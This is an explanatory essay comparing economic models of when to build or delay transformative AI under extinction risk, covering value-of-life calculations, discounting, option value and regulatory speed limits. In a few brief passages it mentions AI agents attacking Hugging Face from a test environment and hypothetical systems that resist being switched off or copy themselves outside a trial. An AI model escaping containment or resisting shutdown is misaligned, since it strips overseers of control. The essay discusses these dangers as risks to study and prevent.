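Better estimates of the value of a statistical life would not settle which γ is right. Economists estimate γ from other behaviour, such as how people save and how they react to changes in income. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that are mostly above 1, but warn that nobody knows whether a γ estimated from people's saving also describes how cautious humanity should be about its own survival.

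### One planner, many people

People with different incomes should want different policies even if they agree on every fact. With γ at 2, an American who consumes half the average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption. By Jones's rule, that person would switch on an AI that produced 10% growth as long as the yearly extinction risk stayed below 4%. For somebody who consumes twice the average, the risk would have to stay below 0.77%. Jones expects people in the poorest countries to be the most willing to accept the risk, because extra income would change their lives most. They benefit only if they share in the growth, and his model assumes that everybody's consumption rises at the same rate.

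The function also fails for most people in the world, who live on less than about $11,400 a year. Below that level, which is about 29% of average American consumption on Jones's figures, a year of life becomes worth less than a year's consumption. Jones acknowledges that this makes no sense, citing the economist Sherwin Rosen's point that people have to be alive to consume anything. A function based on American safety choices is therefore a poor guide to what risks most people would accept.

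Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the real decisions, rather than a planner who weighs everyone equally, and think that these people's careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. Jones wonders in his slides whether entrepreneurs are simply not very risk averse. If a company's founder has log utility and everyone else has a γ of 2, the founder would run the AI in Jones's first example for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction, while the others would stop after four and a half years, at a 4% chance.

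### Extinction as many single deaths

The models treat a 10% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces a 10% chance of dying either way. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) expresses the same equivalence through the rate at which society should discount the future, which is the individual death rate plus the extinction risk minus the birth rate. A point of extinction risk therefore counts as much as a point of ordinary mortality. Jones notes that many people instinctively feel that the two are different, and that following this instinct could lead to lower cutoffs.

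There are reasons to trust the instinct. The survivors of a plague that kills a tenth of the population can have children, rebuild their towns and remember the dead, but after extinction nobody can. Growiec and Prettner cite an evolutionary argument that parents can insure against their own deaths by having children, but a species has no such insurance against a danger that strikes everyone at once. On that view, people who accept fairly high personal risks could sensibly refuse the same risk for humanity.

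Suppose the planner in Jones's richer model has a γ of 2 and regards extinction as twice as bad as the same number of separate deaths. The cutoff for AI that brings only 10% growth then falls from 4.9% to 2.5%. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff falls from 29% to 17%, which is still above the researchers' median of 10%.

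## How the weight given to existential risk changes the choice

Counting extinction as twice as bad as the same number of separate deaths is only one way to give existential risk more weight. People who want policymakers to weigh the danger more heavily may mean any of four things:

- Extinction is more probable than policymakers assume.
- Extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths it would cause.
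- Future people count, so extinction also costs every later generation.
- The discount rate, the yearly rate at which future benefits and losses count for less, should be lower.

The probability of extinction is a question of fact, so evidence could change someone's estimate of it. A higher probability is a reason for caution even for someone who cares only about their own life. The other three are value judgements, and people who agree on every fact can still disagree about them.

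Those judgements also favour different policies. A disaster that kills 99% of people and one that kills everybody differ by about 82 million deaths, a small part of the total. Someone who thinks extinction is bad beyond the deaths it causes will regard that difference as enormous, and may want refuges where a few thousand people could survive. Someone who counts future generations will want the refuges too, and will also worry about permanent harms that kill nobody, such as a dictatorship that AI makes impossible to remove. A lower discount rate gives more weight to the distant future, including both the future that extinction would destroy and the long lives that AI might bring, so it can favour either caution or speed.

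### A year's delay in numbers

Suppose a government could delay a very powerful AI system by a year and use the time to make it safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. If the system would end all those deaths at once, 62 million people would die during a year's delay who would otherwise have lived. In a world of 8.2 billion people, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average. The delay therefore saves lives on balance only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points.

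This calculation uses an invented case, and no medicine could prevent every death. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold falls to 0.076 points. A slow rollout does not lower it in the same way, because starting a year later delays every later stage by a year, so the same number of extra people die over a longer period.

The table shows how the threshold changes with each kind of weight. Every row except the second assumes that AI would end all deaths. The rows on future people assume that a round 100 million people would be born every year forever if humanity survived.

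| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Only people now alive count | 0.76 points |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.076 points |
| The estimated probability of extinction doubles | 0.76 points |
| Extinction is twice as bad as its deaths | 0.38 points |
| Future people count, with a 5% discount rate | 0.61 points |
| Future people count, with a 1% discount rate | 0.34 points |
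| Future people count, with a 0.1% discount rate | 0.06 points |

Doubling the estimated probability of catastrophe doesn't change the threshold, but it changes how much a delay is likely to achieve. Suppose a year of safety work removes a tenth of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 5% expects the delay to remove 0.5 percentage points, which is too little to justify it if only people now alive count. At 10%, the expected reduction is a full point, and they should support the delay.

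The two would respond differently to new evidence. If it halved the second person's estimate to 5%, that person should stop supporting the delay. A third person whose estimate was already 5%, but who counted future people with a 1% discount rate, would still support it, because 0.5 points is above that person's threshold of 0.34.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He takes a person-affecting view, on which only effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose, count. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. Superintelligence might give everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At about 0.07% a year,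 that means a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everybody at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The 97% cutoff assumes that people would live extremely long lives and that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as one now. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would be 33%. With a 3% discount rate, 40 years of life are worth about 18 years today and 1,400 years about 33, so the cutoff falls from 97% to 44%.

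A choice between now and never also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom's next model lets the risk of a launch fall by a fixed share each year. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death before the launch, m₁ the chance after a successful one, r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk and ρ the discount rate. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk of launching is above

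(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r + ρ).

With no discounting and a risk that falls 10% a year, waiting is best until the risk falls to 18.6%. People who face a 20% risk should therefore wait about eight months. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each cell shows the best delay with no discounting, then at a 3% discount rate.

| Share of the risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
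|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none / none | none / none | none / never launch | none / never launch |
| 1% | none / none | none / none | none / 29 years | 14 years / 76 years |
| 10% | none / none | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 years / 11.3 years | 13.8 years / 15.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months / 8 months | 2.6 years / 2.6 years | 3.9 years / 3.9 years | 4.6 years / 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months / 8 months | 1.3 years / 1.3 years | 1.7 years / 1.7 years | 1.9 years / 1.9 years |

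Most of the delays are under ten years. The longest occur at intermediate rates of safety progress, because a long wait is unnecessary when progress is fast and pointless when it is very slow. Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the discount rate is quite high. That is true when safety work removes at least a tenth of the risk each year. If it removes only 1% a year and the initial risk is 50%, a 3% discount rate changes the advice from launching now to waiting 29 years. Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk, so nobody knows which rate applies.

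The short delays also depend on a simplification that overstates how many people would die during the wait. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would kill 22% of people within a decade. By his own count of 170,000 deaths a day, the real figure is about 0.76% a year, or less than 8% in a decade, because most people are far from old age. With 0.76% in his formula, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls 10% a year is about eleven years instead of eight months. The true answer would be somewhat shorter, because today's population will die faster as it ages, but still much nearer to ten years than to one.

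Discounting has the opposite effect if life after the launch is also much better, because someone impatient to enjoy that life loses more by waiting. When Bostrom assumes that life afterwards is twice as good, the best delay for a 50% risk that falls 10% a year drops from 11.3 years to 6.7 at a 3% discount rate.

#### When to pause, and for whom

Bostrom's most developed model splits the wait into the time before anyone can build the system and a pause between building it and fully releasing it. He expects safety research to progress fastest in the first weeks or months of the pause, when researchers can study the real system, and to slow after about a year. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years. In several scenarios, this means speeding up development before the pause.

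The advice assumes that a finished system does little harm before its release. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, so a developer that pauses a dangerous system still has to contain it. Someone could also steal the system during the pause. Both risks make the months after completion more dangerous than in Bostrom's model, which weakens the case for finishing the system sooner.

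The best delay also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the coming year, so a year's delay is worthwhile for them if it lowers extinction risk by more than 0.07 percentage points. For a sick person with a 5% chance of dying, the reduction would have to be about 5 percentage points. Bostrom adds that people with poor lives have less to lose and more to gain, so a policy that prioritizes the worst off should set an earlier launch date. The poor would gain only if the new medicine reached them, which he assumes in his model.

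### Replies to Bostrom

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom present a striking case for speed and, when someone objects, answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom says that the models support no particular policy, and in the discussion under the paper he writes that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and is therefore worth examining separately. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but he left the analysis that includes future generations for later work, which he says "might never get done". A policymaker who reads only Bostrom's paper therefore sees only the half of the argument that concerns existing people.

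Besides their own years of life, many existing people care about their children and grandchildren having good lives and about the world continuing after they die. Bostrom replies that people love their parents as well as their children, so the wish to help older relatives by launching early roughly cancels the wish to protect younger ones by launching late. This reply covers only relatives who are already alive, so concern for parents does not cancel the reason to avoid extinction that comes from hoping for future grandchildren.

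Even modest concern for later generations greatly changes the result. In Bostrom's case of a 20% risk that falls 10% a year, with no discounting and the death rate he assumes, people willing to give up a tenth of their expected years for later generations could wait almost eleven years to launch instead of eight months. The longer wait would reduce the risk at launch from 18.6% to 6.4%.

Like Jones, Bostrom treats a chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of the same share of people. A launch certain to kill 97% of people would therefore pass his first test if the survivors lived 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is an average of 42 years per person. Very few people would accept such a launch. A supporter could answer that a risk everyone shares equally is fairer than a policy that sacrifices most people for a few, but a calculation that only adds up years of life leaves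 out fairness.

Häggström's other objection is about who decides. He argues that most people, if asked what chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would find the question absurd and would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Responding to a similar complaint, Bostrom said that a doctor can work out the tradeoffs of surgery to help a patient who makes the final decision. The analogy doesn't hold for superintelligence, because a patient can refuse surgery but no one could opt out of a launch.

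Finally, Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing medicine, if it arrived without superintelligence, would justify waiting longer. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would carry about the same risk of death as a wait of less than ten years does today. He does not estimate how likely this is, though it could change the best date by decades.

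### When every future person counts

The impersonal view also counts the lives of possible future people. Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* starts from this view, and he now summarizes it as showing that even very long delays in technology can be best if they lower existential risk. This is because extinction would end the future that a delay only postpones. If humanity would otherwise last a billion years, a one-year delay loses about a billionth of the future, while lowering extinction risk by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it in expectation. That reduction in risk would make up for a delay of ten million years.

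Such a long delay would be worthwhile only if nothing else could destroy humanity in the meantime. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next century, which are about 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war, or about 0.03 percentage points a year combined. If a safe superintelligence would remove those dangers, a year's delay makes sense on the impersonal view only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.03 points. That is about a twenty-fifth of the 0.76 points needed if we count only people now alive and assume AI would end all deaths.

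Some versions of the impersonal argument rest on far smaller changes in probability. Häggström quotes a 2013 paper by Bostrom as claiming that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives, which implies at least 10¹⁶ future lives. If only people now alive count, the same reduction saves 82 lives on average. *It's Good To Create Happy People*, a blog post that defends the impersonal view, mentions 10⁵² possible future people and reports an estimate by the philosophers William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves that each dollar spent on reducing existential risk adds 10 billion people to the expected future population. Taken literally, this estimate implies that a dollar spent this way would do more good than saving everyone now alive.

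Calculations like these are a poor guide to policy because nobody can measure a change in risk of a millionth of a percentage point. A tax on data centres might slow companies down and lower the risk by that much, or move their work to a less careful country and raise it by that much. The analyst's guess about the direction would outweigh every other cost and benefit. Häggström wrote in a 2016 book that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking Bostrom's 2013 claim literally.

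This objection is much weaker when the danger is large. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5%, and the AI Impacts survey published in September 2026 gives 10%. A measure that removed a hundredth of the risk would lower it by 0.05 percentage points on the older figure and 0.1 on the newer one. Either reduction is larger than the 0.03 points that a year's delay would have to achieve on the impersonal view, and neither depends on a claim about 10⁵² people. The measure's effect is still hard to estimate, but researchers can at least study whether a safeguard stops one attack in a hundred.

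### Why a lower discount rate can favour more risk

Jones shows that whether caring more about the distant future is a reason to accept less risk of extinction depends on what AI does for people's health. In his richer model, future life loses 2% of its value a year without AI. One percentage point of this is the death rate, and the other combines discounting with births, which add new people to the future. Jones replaces the second point with −0.45%, so births add slightly more value than discounting takes away, and future life loses only 0.55% of its value a year.

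| AI gives infinite consumption, γ = 2 | Normal discounting | Less discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate stays the same | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| AI halves the death rate | 30.4% | 91.2% |

If AI does not improve health, the highest extinction risk worth accepting falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future while the ceiling on wellbeing is no higher than before. If AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the value placed on future wellbeing shrinks by 0.05% a year instead of 0.55%. The future is then worth about eleven times as much, and a planner would accept an extinction risk of about 91% to get it.

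The size of this jump comes from the assumptions about population. In Jones's case with no discounting, the population shrinks by 0.55% a year without AI and by 0.05% a year with it, so AI greatly slows humanity's decline. In another example, Jones fixes the number of births and again assumes no discounting. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the number of people alive at any time, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50%. Both examples show that longer lives for every future generation can justify more risk, but the 91% is not a general result.

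Jones's planner also has to choose between adopting AI immediately and never adopting it, whereas someone who cares about the distant future would usually prefer to adopt it later and more safely. With less discounting and halved mortality, a year's delay in the model reduces the value of the future with AI by about half a percent. The planner should therefore accept the delay if it lowers extinction risk by about half a percentage point. A person could consistently prefer a 90% risk of extinction to never having AI and still insist on years of safety work first.

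### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 5% for full-scale nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics, they calculate a 17% chance of at least one such catastrophe in the next hundred years, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

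The estimate is rough, and many experts would put the figure for AI much lower. Shulman and Thornley also assume that a full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, although Shulman expects a milder nuclear winter and puts the likely deaths only "in the billions". Leaving nuclear war out of the estimate would lower the average American's risk from about 1% to about 0.7%.

The case for spending more holds even with much larger errors than that. Suppose a package of vaccines, better laboratory security and AI safety research cost the United States $400 billion over ten years, or about $1,200 per person. At the Transportation Department's $14.2 million per statistical life, it would break even if it lowered each American's chance of death by about 0.008 percentage points, less than a hundredth of a 1% risk. If the real risk were only 0.1%, the package would have to remove about a twelfth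 of it, which is harder but still plausible. Lives saved in other countries would add to the benefit.

Shulman and Thornley, like Bostrom, count mainly people who are alive today, yet the two analyses seem to recommend opposite things. The difference lies in how much each measure sacrifices. The $400 billion package costs as much as governments would pay to save about 28,000 lives. Delaying an AI that would end all deaths by a year would mean 62 million more deaths. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can therefore strongly support testing, research and secure laboratories while opposing a long delay. Someone who expects little from AI in medicine would see a smaller difference, because a delay would then mostly cost money.

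Longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, often argue for preventing catastrophes because extinction would mean an enormous number of good lives are never lived. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot base policy on this argument because many people reject its premise. They also think it "overshoots", since it would have governments demand extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in existential risk.

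One reply is that counting future people equally does not permit unlimited sacrifice. Most people think that foreigners' lives matter as much as their neighbours', but do not believe that a government may take nearly all its citizens' income to help foreigners. A longtermist can accept similar limits. But a finance ministry cannot use such a limit to work out how much risk a billion dollars must remove to be worth spending, as it can with cost-benefit analysis.

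Shulman and Thornley see a smaller role for longtermism in politics. They argue that longtermists can persuade people to pay for things that help later generations much more than present ones, such as refuges from which people could rebuild civilisation, and that the government should then spend as much on them as its citizens are willing to pay. If each American were willing to pay $10 a year, the budget would be about $3.4 billion a year.

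Shulman and Thornley claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. This is plausible for pandemics, where vaccines and protective equipment cost little compared with the value of the lives they would save, but less certain for AI. If cheap measures left most of the danger from AI in place and only a long, expensive slowdown could remove it, the two policies would differ greatly.

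### Governments and contested values

Philosophers have not settled whether to count people who might never exist. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* sets out the intuitions on each side. Future lives could contain everything that makes present lives worth living, including joy, knowledge and love. On the other hand, if we decline to create a happy person, nobody is worse off.

The public's view is also unclear. In the discussion under his paper, Bostrom argued that governments spend far more on present citizens than on problems such as nuclear waste, and burden later generations with debt. His opponent replied that governments do plan for nuclear waste over centuries, and that nearly any politician would call it a catastrophe if everybody became infertile but otherwise lived happily. Another commenter cited a survey by the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in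 which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. These points are consistent with people caring about humanity's future, but much less than about their own families.

A government that counts only people now alive is still making a contested choice about how much future generations matter, and so is one that applies a discount rate to the next century. But a government can often act without settling that question. If a safeguard is worth its cost to people alive today, as many cheap ones probably are, those who also count future generations have even more reason to support it. The government has to take a side only on measures whose benefits go mainly to people not yet born.

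If a government needs public support to impose large sacrifices on behalf of future generations, such as a long halt to AI, then companies also need public support to launch superintelligence. The bet that 1,400-year lives are worth a substantial risk of extinction rests on values that many people do not share, and everyone would bear the risk. In one poll, most Americans said AI was moving too fast. They were not asked to weigh longer lives against the danger, so the poll does not show how they would vote on a launch, but it gives companies little reason to assume that they already have the public's consent.

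## Waiting, learning and irreversible harm

A government that is unsure whether to allow a risky technology can wait until it knows more. Waiting is useful when some of the harm would be permanent and better information is on its way. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". It can justify delay even for someone who expects to gain by going ahead today.

Suppose a country can adopt an AI system this year or next year, and only those two years matter. A safe system brings $10 billion of benefits in each year of use. The system has a 20% chance of containing a hidden flaw, which would have no effect in the first year and cause $60 billion of damage in the second. The country cannot remove the system after adopting it. By the start of the second year, researchers will know whether the flaw exists.

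Adopting now brings $10 billion in the first year. In the second year there is an 80% chance of gaining another $10 billion and a 20% chance of losing $60 billion, an average loss of $4 billion. Adopting now is therefore worth $6 billion on average, more than never adopting. Waiting is worth $8 billion on average, because the country adopts in the second year only if the system is safe. Waiting gives up $10 billion in benefits and avoids an expected $12 billion of damage.

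| Situation | Adopt now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is permanent and the answer arrives next year | $6 billion | $8 billion |
| The country can remove the system when it learns of the flaw | $18 billion | $8 billion |
| The answer never arrives | $6 billion | $0 |
| The flaw would cost $30 billion | $12 billion | $8 billion |

Waiting is the better choice only in the first row. The last row suggests that industries should adopt the same technology at different times, since a flaw would do more damage in some than in others.

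### Acemoglu and Lensman's slow start

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends this reasoning to a whole economy. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that people discover seriously harmful uses for it. If a disaster happens, every industry using the technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability, and some industries cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning.

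The planner starts with a probability μ that a disaster will happen at some point, and lowers it each year that passes without one. Let O and N be the output an industry gets from the old and new technologies, growing at rates gₒ and gₙ. The damage from a disaster is δ times N, the yearly chance of a disaster that is coming is λ, and the chance that an industry cannot switch back is η. If the new technology suits every industry equally well, an industry should use it when

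N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − gₙ)],

where ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the extra output from using the new technology this year. The right side is the yearly chance of a disaster that the industry cannot escape, multiplied by what it would then lose for ever, which is the output it could have had from the old technology plus the damage in excess of the new technology's output.

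Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance of disaster, twice the 10% that AI researchers gave for existential risk in a survey, to include lesser harms as well. They assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive, and that half of the industries using the technology could not stop using it. Damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output, the old technology improves 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. For two growth rates of the new technology, their formula gives the following timetable.

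| | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First industries adopt | year 18 | year 9 |
| Share of industries using it in year 30 | 29% | 14% |
| Share of industries using it in year 40 | 78% | 30% |
| All industries use it | year 43 | year 59 |

Adoption starts slowly for two reasons. The new technology is at first no better than the old one, so an industry that waits loses little. The planner also learns from each year without a disaster, and the estimated chance of one falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 such years and to about 3% after 40.

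The faster-growing technology reaches its first industries sooner, because it overtakes the old one sooner, but takes 16 years longer to reach all industries. Damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster growth makes a permanent mistake more harmful. At a 4% discount rate, permanent damage has a present value of about 71 times its first year's amount if growth is 2.6%, and 500 times if growth is 3.8%. A delay of a few years loses only the extra output of those years.

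This result holds only if the damage exceeds what the new technology produces. In industries where the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The multiple is so large in the 3.8% case because growth is just below the discount rate. The model does not work for growth above the discount rate, so it cannot show how to handle AI that raises growth to 10% or 30% a year.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the technology improves at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it, so less is lost by waiting. In practice, AI companies fund new models partly with customer revenue, so slow adoption would probably slow improvement too.

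Their argument for regulation depends less on these numbers. A company that bears only part of the damage will adopt too soon. In their example, companies bear only the square root of the damage, so an industry that would do four units of harm bears two, while one that would do one unit bears all of it and adopts on time. The most harmful industries adopt about 13 years too early with the slower technology and 19 years too early with the faster one. A tax on using the new technology can correct this if the industries that do the most harm also bear the most. If they don't, as might happen when social media companies profit from disinformation that damages democracy, a single tax rate leaves industries adopting in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the most dangerous industries from using the technology until a set date, while the others choose freely.

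### Learning by using

The planner in that model learns just as much from a technology nobody uses as from a widely used one. Gans (2024) shows that the advice can change if regulators learn about harms from real-world use. Faster adoption then generally looks better, because regulators can discover problems and respond to them sooner. The case for faster adoption is even stronger if people can stop using the technology.

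In the two-year example, if nobody can discover the flaw without using the system, waiting is worth nothing and adopting everywhere is worth $6 billion. But the country could try the system in a tenth of its territory, gain $1 billion in the first year and learn whether the flaw exists. If the system is safe, the whole country adopts it in the second year, which adds $8 billion in expected value. If it is flawed, the trial region suffers $6 billion of damage, an expected loss of $1.2 billion. The trial is worth $7.8 billion in total, and a smaller one that revealed as much would be worth slightly more.

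The choice between early use and delay therefore depends on what a small trial can reveal and whether its harm stays small. A trial in one school district can show whether chatbots damage learning, because researchers can compare test scores there with scores elsewhere. A small trial would reveal much less about an AI system that behaves well until it controls enough of the economy to resist being switched off. The trial also would not stay small if the system could copy itself onto computers outside the trial area.

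Nobody would be left to learn from a failure that caused extinction, so people have to learn from smaller ones, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use in a few industries might teach people about safety, and leave the question to later research. Rules meant to gain time can also reduce how much people learn, because developers who leave a field stop finding out which of its products are dangerous. Gans cites a finding by the economists Galasso and Luo that patenting on implants fell 35% when companies faced a possible extension of product liability.

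### An adaptive speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and cannot scale it back down. Both scaling up and letting time pass can reveal whether the technology is good or bad. The company may know more than the regulator, and it cares relatively less about harm, or gains relatively more from success, than the rest of society.

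They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may have grown by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose for that date if it controlled the company and had only its own information. The company can choose any scale up to the cap without paying tax, but it may not exceed the cap. The cap is adaptive because the regulator's plan for next year depends on what it learns this year. For example, it might allow a model ten times larger next year if tests go well, and no increase if they go badly.

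Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator must choose a rule without knowing what the company knows or how willing it is to gamble. For each rule, they consider the company that would leave society worst off. The speed limit makes that worst outcome as good as possible.

The proof has two parts. First, no rule can guarantee more than the regulator's own plan delivers, because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then no rule can do better than the plan. Second, the speed limit guarantees at least this much, because the company can depart from the plan only by going more slowly. A company more willing to gamble than society will slow down only if it has bad news or expects to learn something worth waiting for, and its caution then also benefits everyone else.

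Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if there are finitely many technology levels, this is the only rule that offers the best guarantee and that the regulator would never want to replace later. Companies therefore have less reason to expect that they can push ahead and then bargain for a looser rule. The result still holds if waiting also gives researchers time to make the technology safer.

Because the limit guards against the worst company, it can needlessly delay an ordinary one. A company with private proof that its system is safe must still wait until the regulator learns this too. Another rule might do better on average if the regulator had a good idea of which companies it faced. The limit also cannot speed up a company that is too cautious. The model has only one company, so it leaves out the possibility that a competitor overtakes a company while it waits.

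Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should decide. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, since people have so far learned a great deal from scaling up without significant harm. That is some evidence for learning by doing, though a safe record with weak systems is less informative about much stronger ones.

### State risk and step risk

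The world may already be at risk while a regulator waits. Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk. State risk builds up with time spent at a capability level, as when thousands of nuclear missiles are left on alert. Step risk comes with each advance to a higher level, such as switching on a more powerful AI system for the first time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction to AI companies. Slowing development adds months of state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged, because the company still takes the same steps. A pause stops the step risk while it lasts, but the state risk from existing models continues.

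Suppose a company needs 18 months to build a certain system. Its models carry a state risk of 1% a month, and the advances carry a step risk of 10% in total. Over 18 months these add up to 0.28, so the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.28), or about 24%. If the company takes 30 months and does nothing else differently, the sum rises to 0.40 and the chance to 33%. The extra year lowers the chance of catastrophe only if safety work reduces the sum by more than 30%.

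Someone deciding when to launch a superintelligence faces a similar choice. Gan credits Binder (2021) and Bostrom with a rule that compares the safety gained by waiting with the danger of waiting. Suppose the world runs a yearly risk λ of destroying itself by other means, and a successful launch would end that risk. Humanity gets through only if it survives until the launch and the launch goes well. Another year of waiting lowers the first chance by the fraction λ. If R is the risk of the launch, the year raises the second chance by the fall in R divided by 1 − R. Waiting is worthwhile while that gain is larger than λ. If safety work removes a share r of the launch risk each year, the time to stop waiting comes when

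R = λ/(λ + r).

With λ at 0.1% and r at 10%, the launch should go ahead once its risk falls to about 1%. If the risk starts at 20%, that would take about 29 years. Waiting would raise humanity's chance of survival from 80% to about 96%, after allowing for a 3% chance of some other disaster in the meantime.

Bostrom's much shorter delays come from the same formula, with each person's risk of dying in place of humanity's risk of extinction. Individuals are far more likely to die in a given year than humanity is to go extinct, so people who care mainly about their own survival will launch sooner, as will a government that fears being destroyed. If a government put its yearly risk of being destroyed at 1%, it would launch at a risk of about 9%.

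### Can faster growth be safer?

Binder's rule treats the background danger as fixed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask how economic growth changes it. They point out that earlier work on the tradeoff assumed there was no risk without growth. If dangerous technologies already exist, growth can lower the danger by bringing solutions sooner and by making people rich enough to pay for safety. They conclude that total risk is typically lowest at a positive growth rate, which "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth raises income and lowers total risk.

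If all risk is state risk, faster technological progress raises the chance of survival. Suppose the world must pass through a range of technology levels at which the chance of catastrophe is 0.5% a year. If that takes 100 years, the chance of survival is about 61%. If technology advances twice as fast, it takes 50 years and the chance rises to about 78%. A world that stops partway faces the 0.5% risk every year indefinitely, so its chance of survival falls towards zero.

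Getting through a dangerous period helps only if the period after it is safer. In their 2024 draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect this. In their model, each new technology raises the danger unless people give up some consumption to control it. People accept the danger at first, but as they get richer they value survival more relative to extra consumption, as in Jones's models, and spend more on safety. The yearly risk rises and then falls, a pattern named the "existential risk Kuznets curve" after a similar curve economists use for pollution.

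They illustrate the curve by assuming a risk aversion γ of 1.5, technology growth of 2% a year and a yearly risk of 0.1% today. Under these assumptions, the yearly risk rises for about 25 years and then declines, and civilisation has about a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden leap that moved technology ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

That is a small gain for so much progress, and it would disappear if the leap itself carried even a 1.1% chance of catastrophe. AI researchers' median estimate of the danger from AI is 10%. Faster growth lowers the risk in this model largely because people give up most of the consumption that growth makes possible. Once they start spending on safety, consumption eventually grows only 0.8% a year although technology still grows 2%, so the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy halves about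 every 58 years.

#### Assumptions behind the result

The conclusion depends on γ being above 1. At 1 or below, richer people still value extra consumption so much that they never cut the yearly risk fast enough, and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. The conclusion also assumes a planner who acts for the whole world and responds sensibly to the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently bad policy can reverse the result. Finally, a richer society must be able to lower its risk by holding consumption steady and spending all its extra income on safety.

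They also assume that growth speeds up every technology equally. If dangerous technologies accelerate while safeguards arrive on a fixed timetable, faster progress can be fatal, and in one of their examples it reduces the chance of survival from positive to zero. Speeding up all technology might therefore be safe even if speeding up AI alone is not. This matters because people who want to slow AI down usually complain that capabilities are advancing faster than safety research, law and international agreements.

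The last big assumption is that step risk, the risk each experiment carries, is the same however quickly scientists do the experiments. If so, speeding up only brings the risk forward. But if hurried experiments are more dangerous, growth can be too fast. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog's commentary on the latest draft, quotes the result that the safest growth rate is then finite but still positive as long as there is any state risk.

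Suppose existing technology carries a yearly risk of 0.1%, and doubling the pace of development quadruples the yearly step risk. The table shows the sum of the yearly risks over the progress that would take ten years at today's pace.

| Pace of development | Years needed | Total if step risk is 0.4% a year today | Total if step risk is 0.025% a year today |
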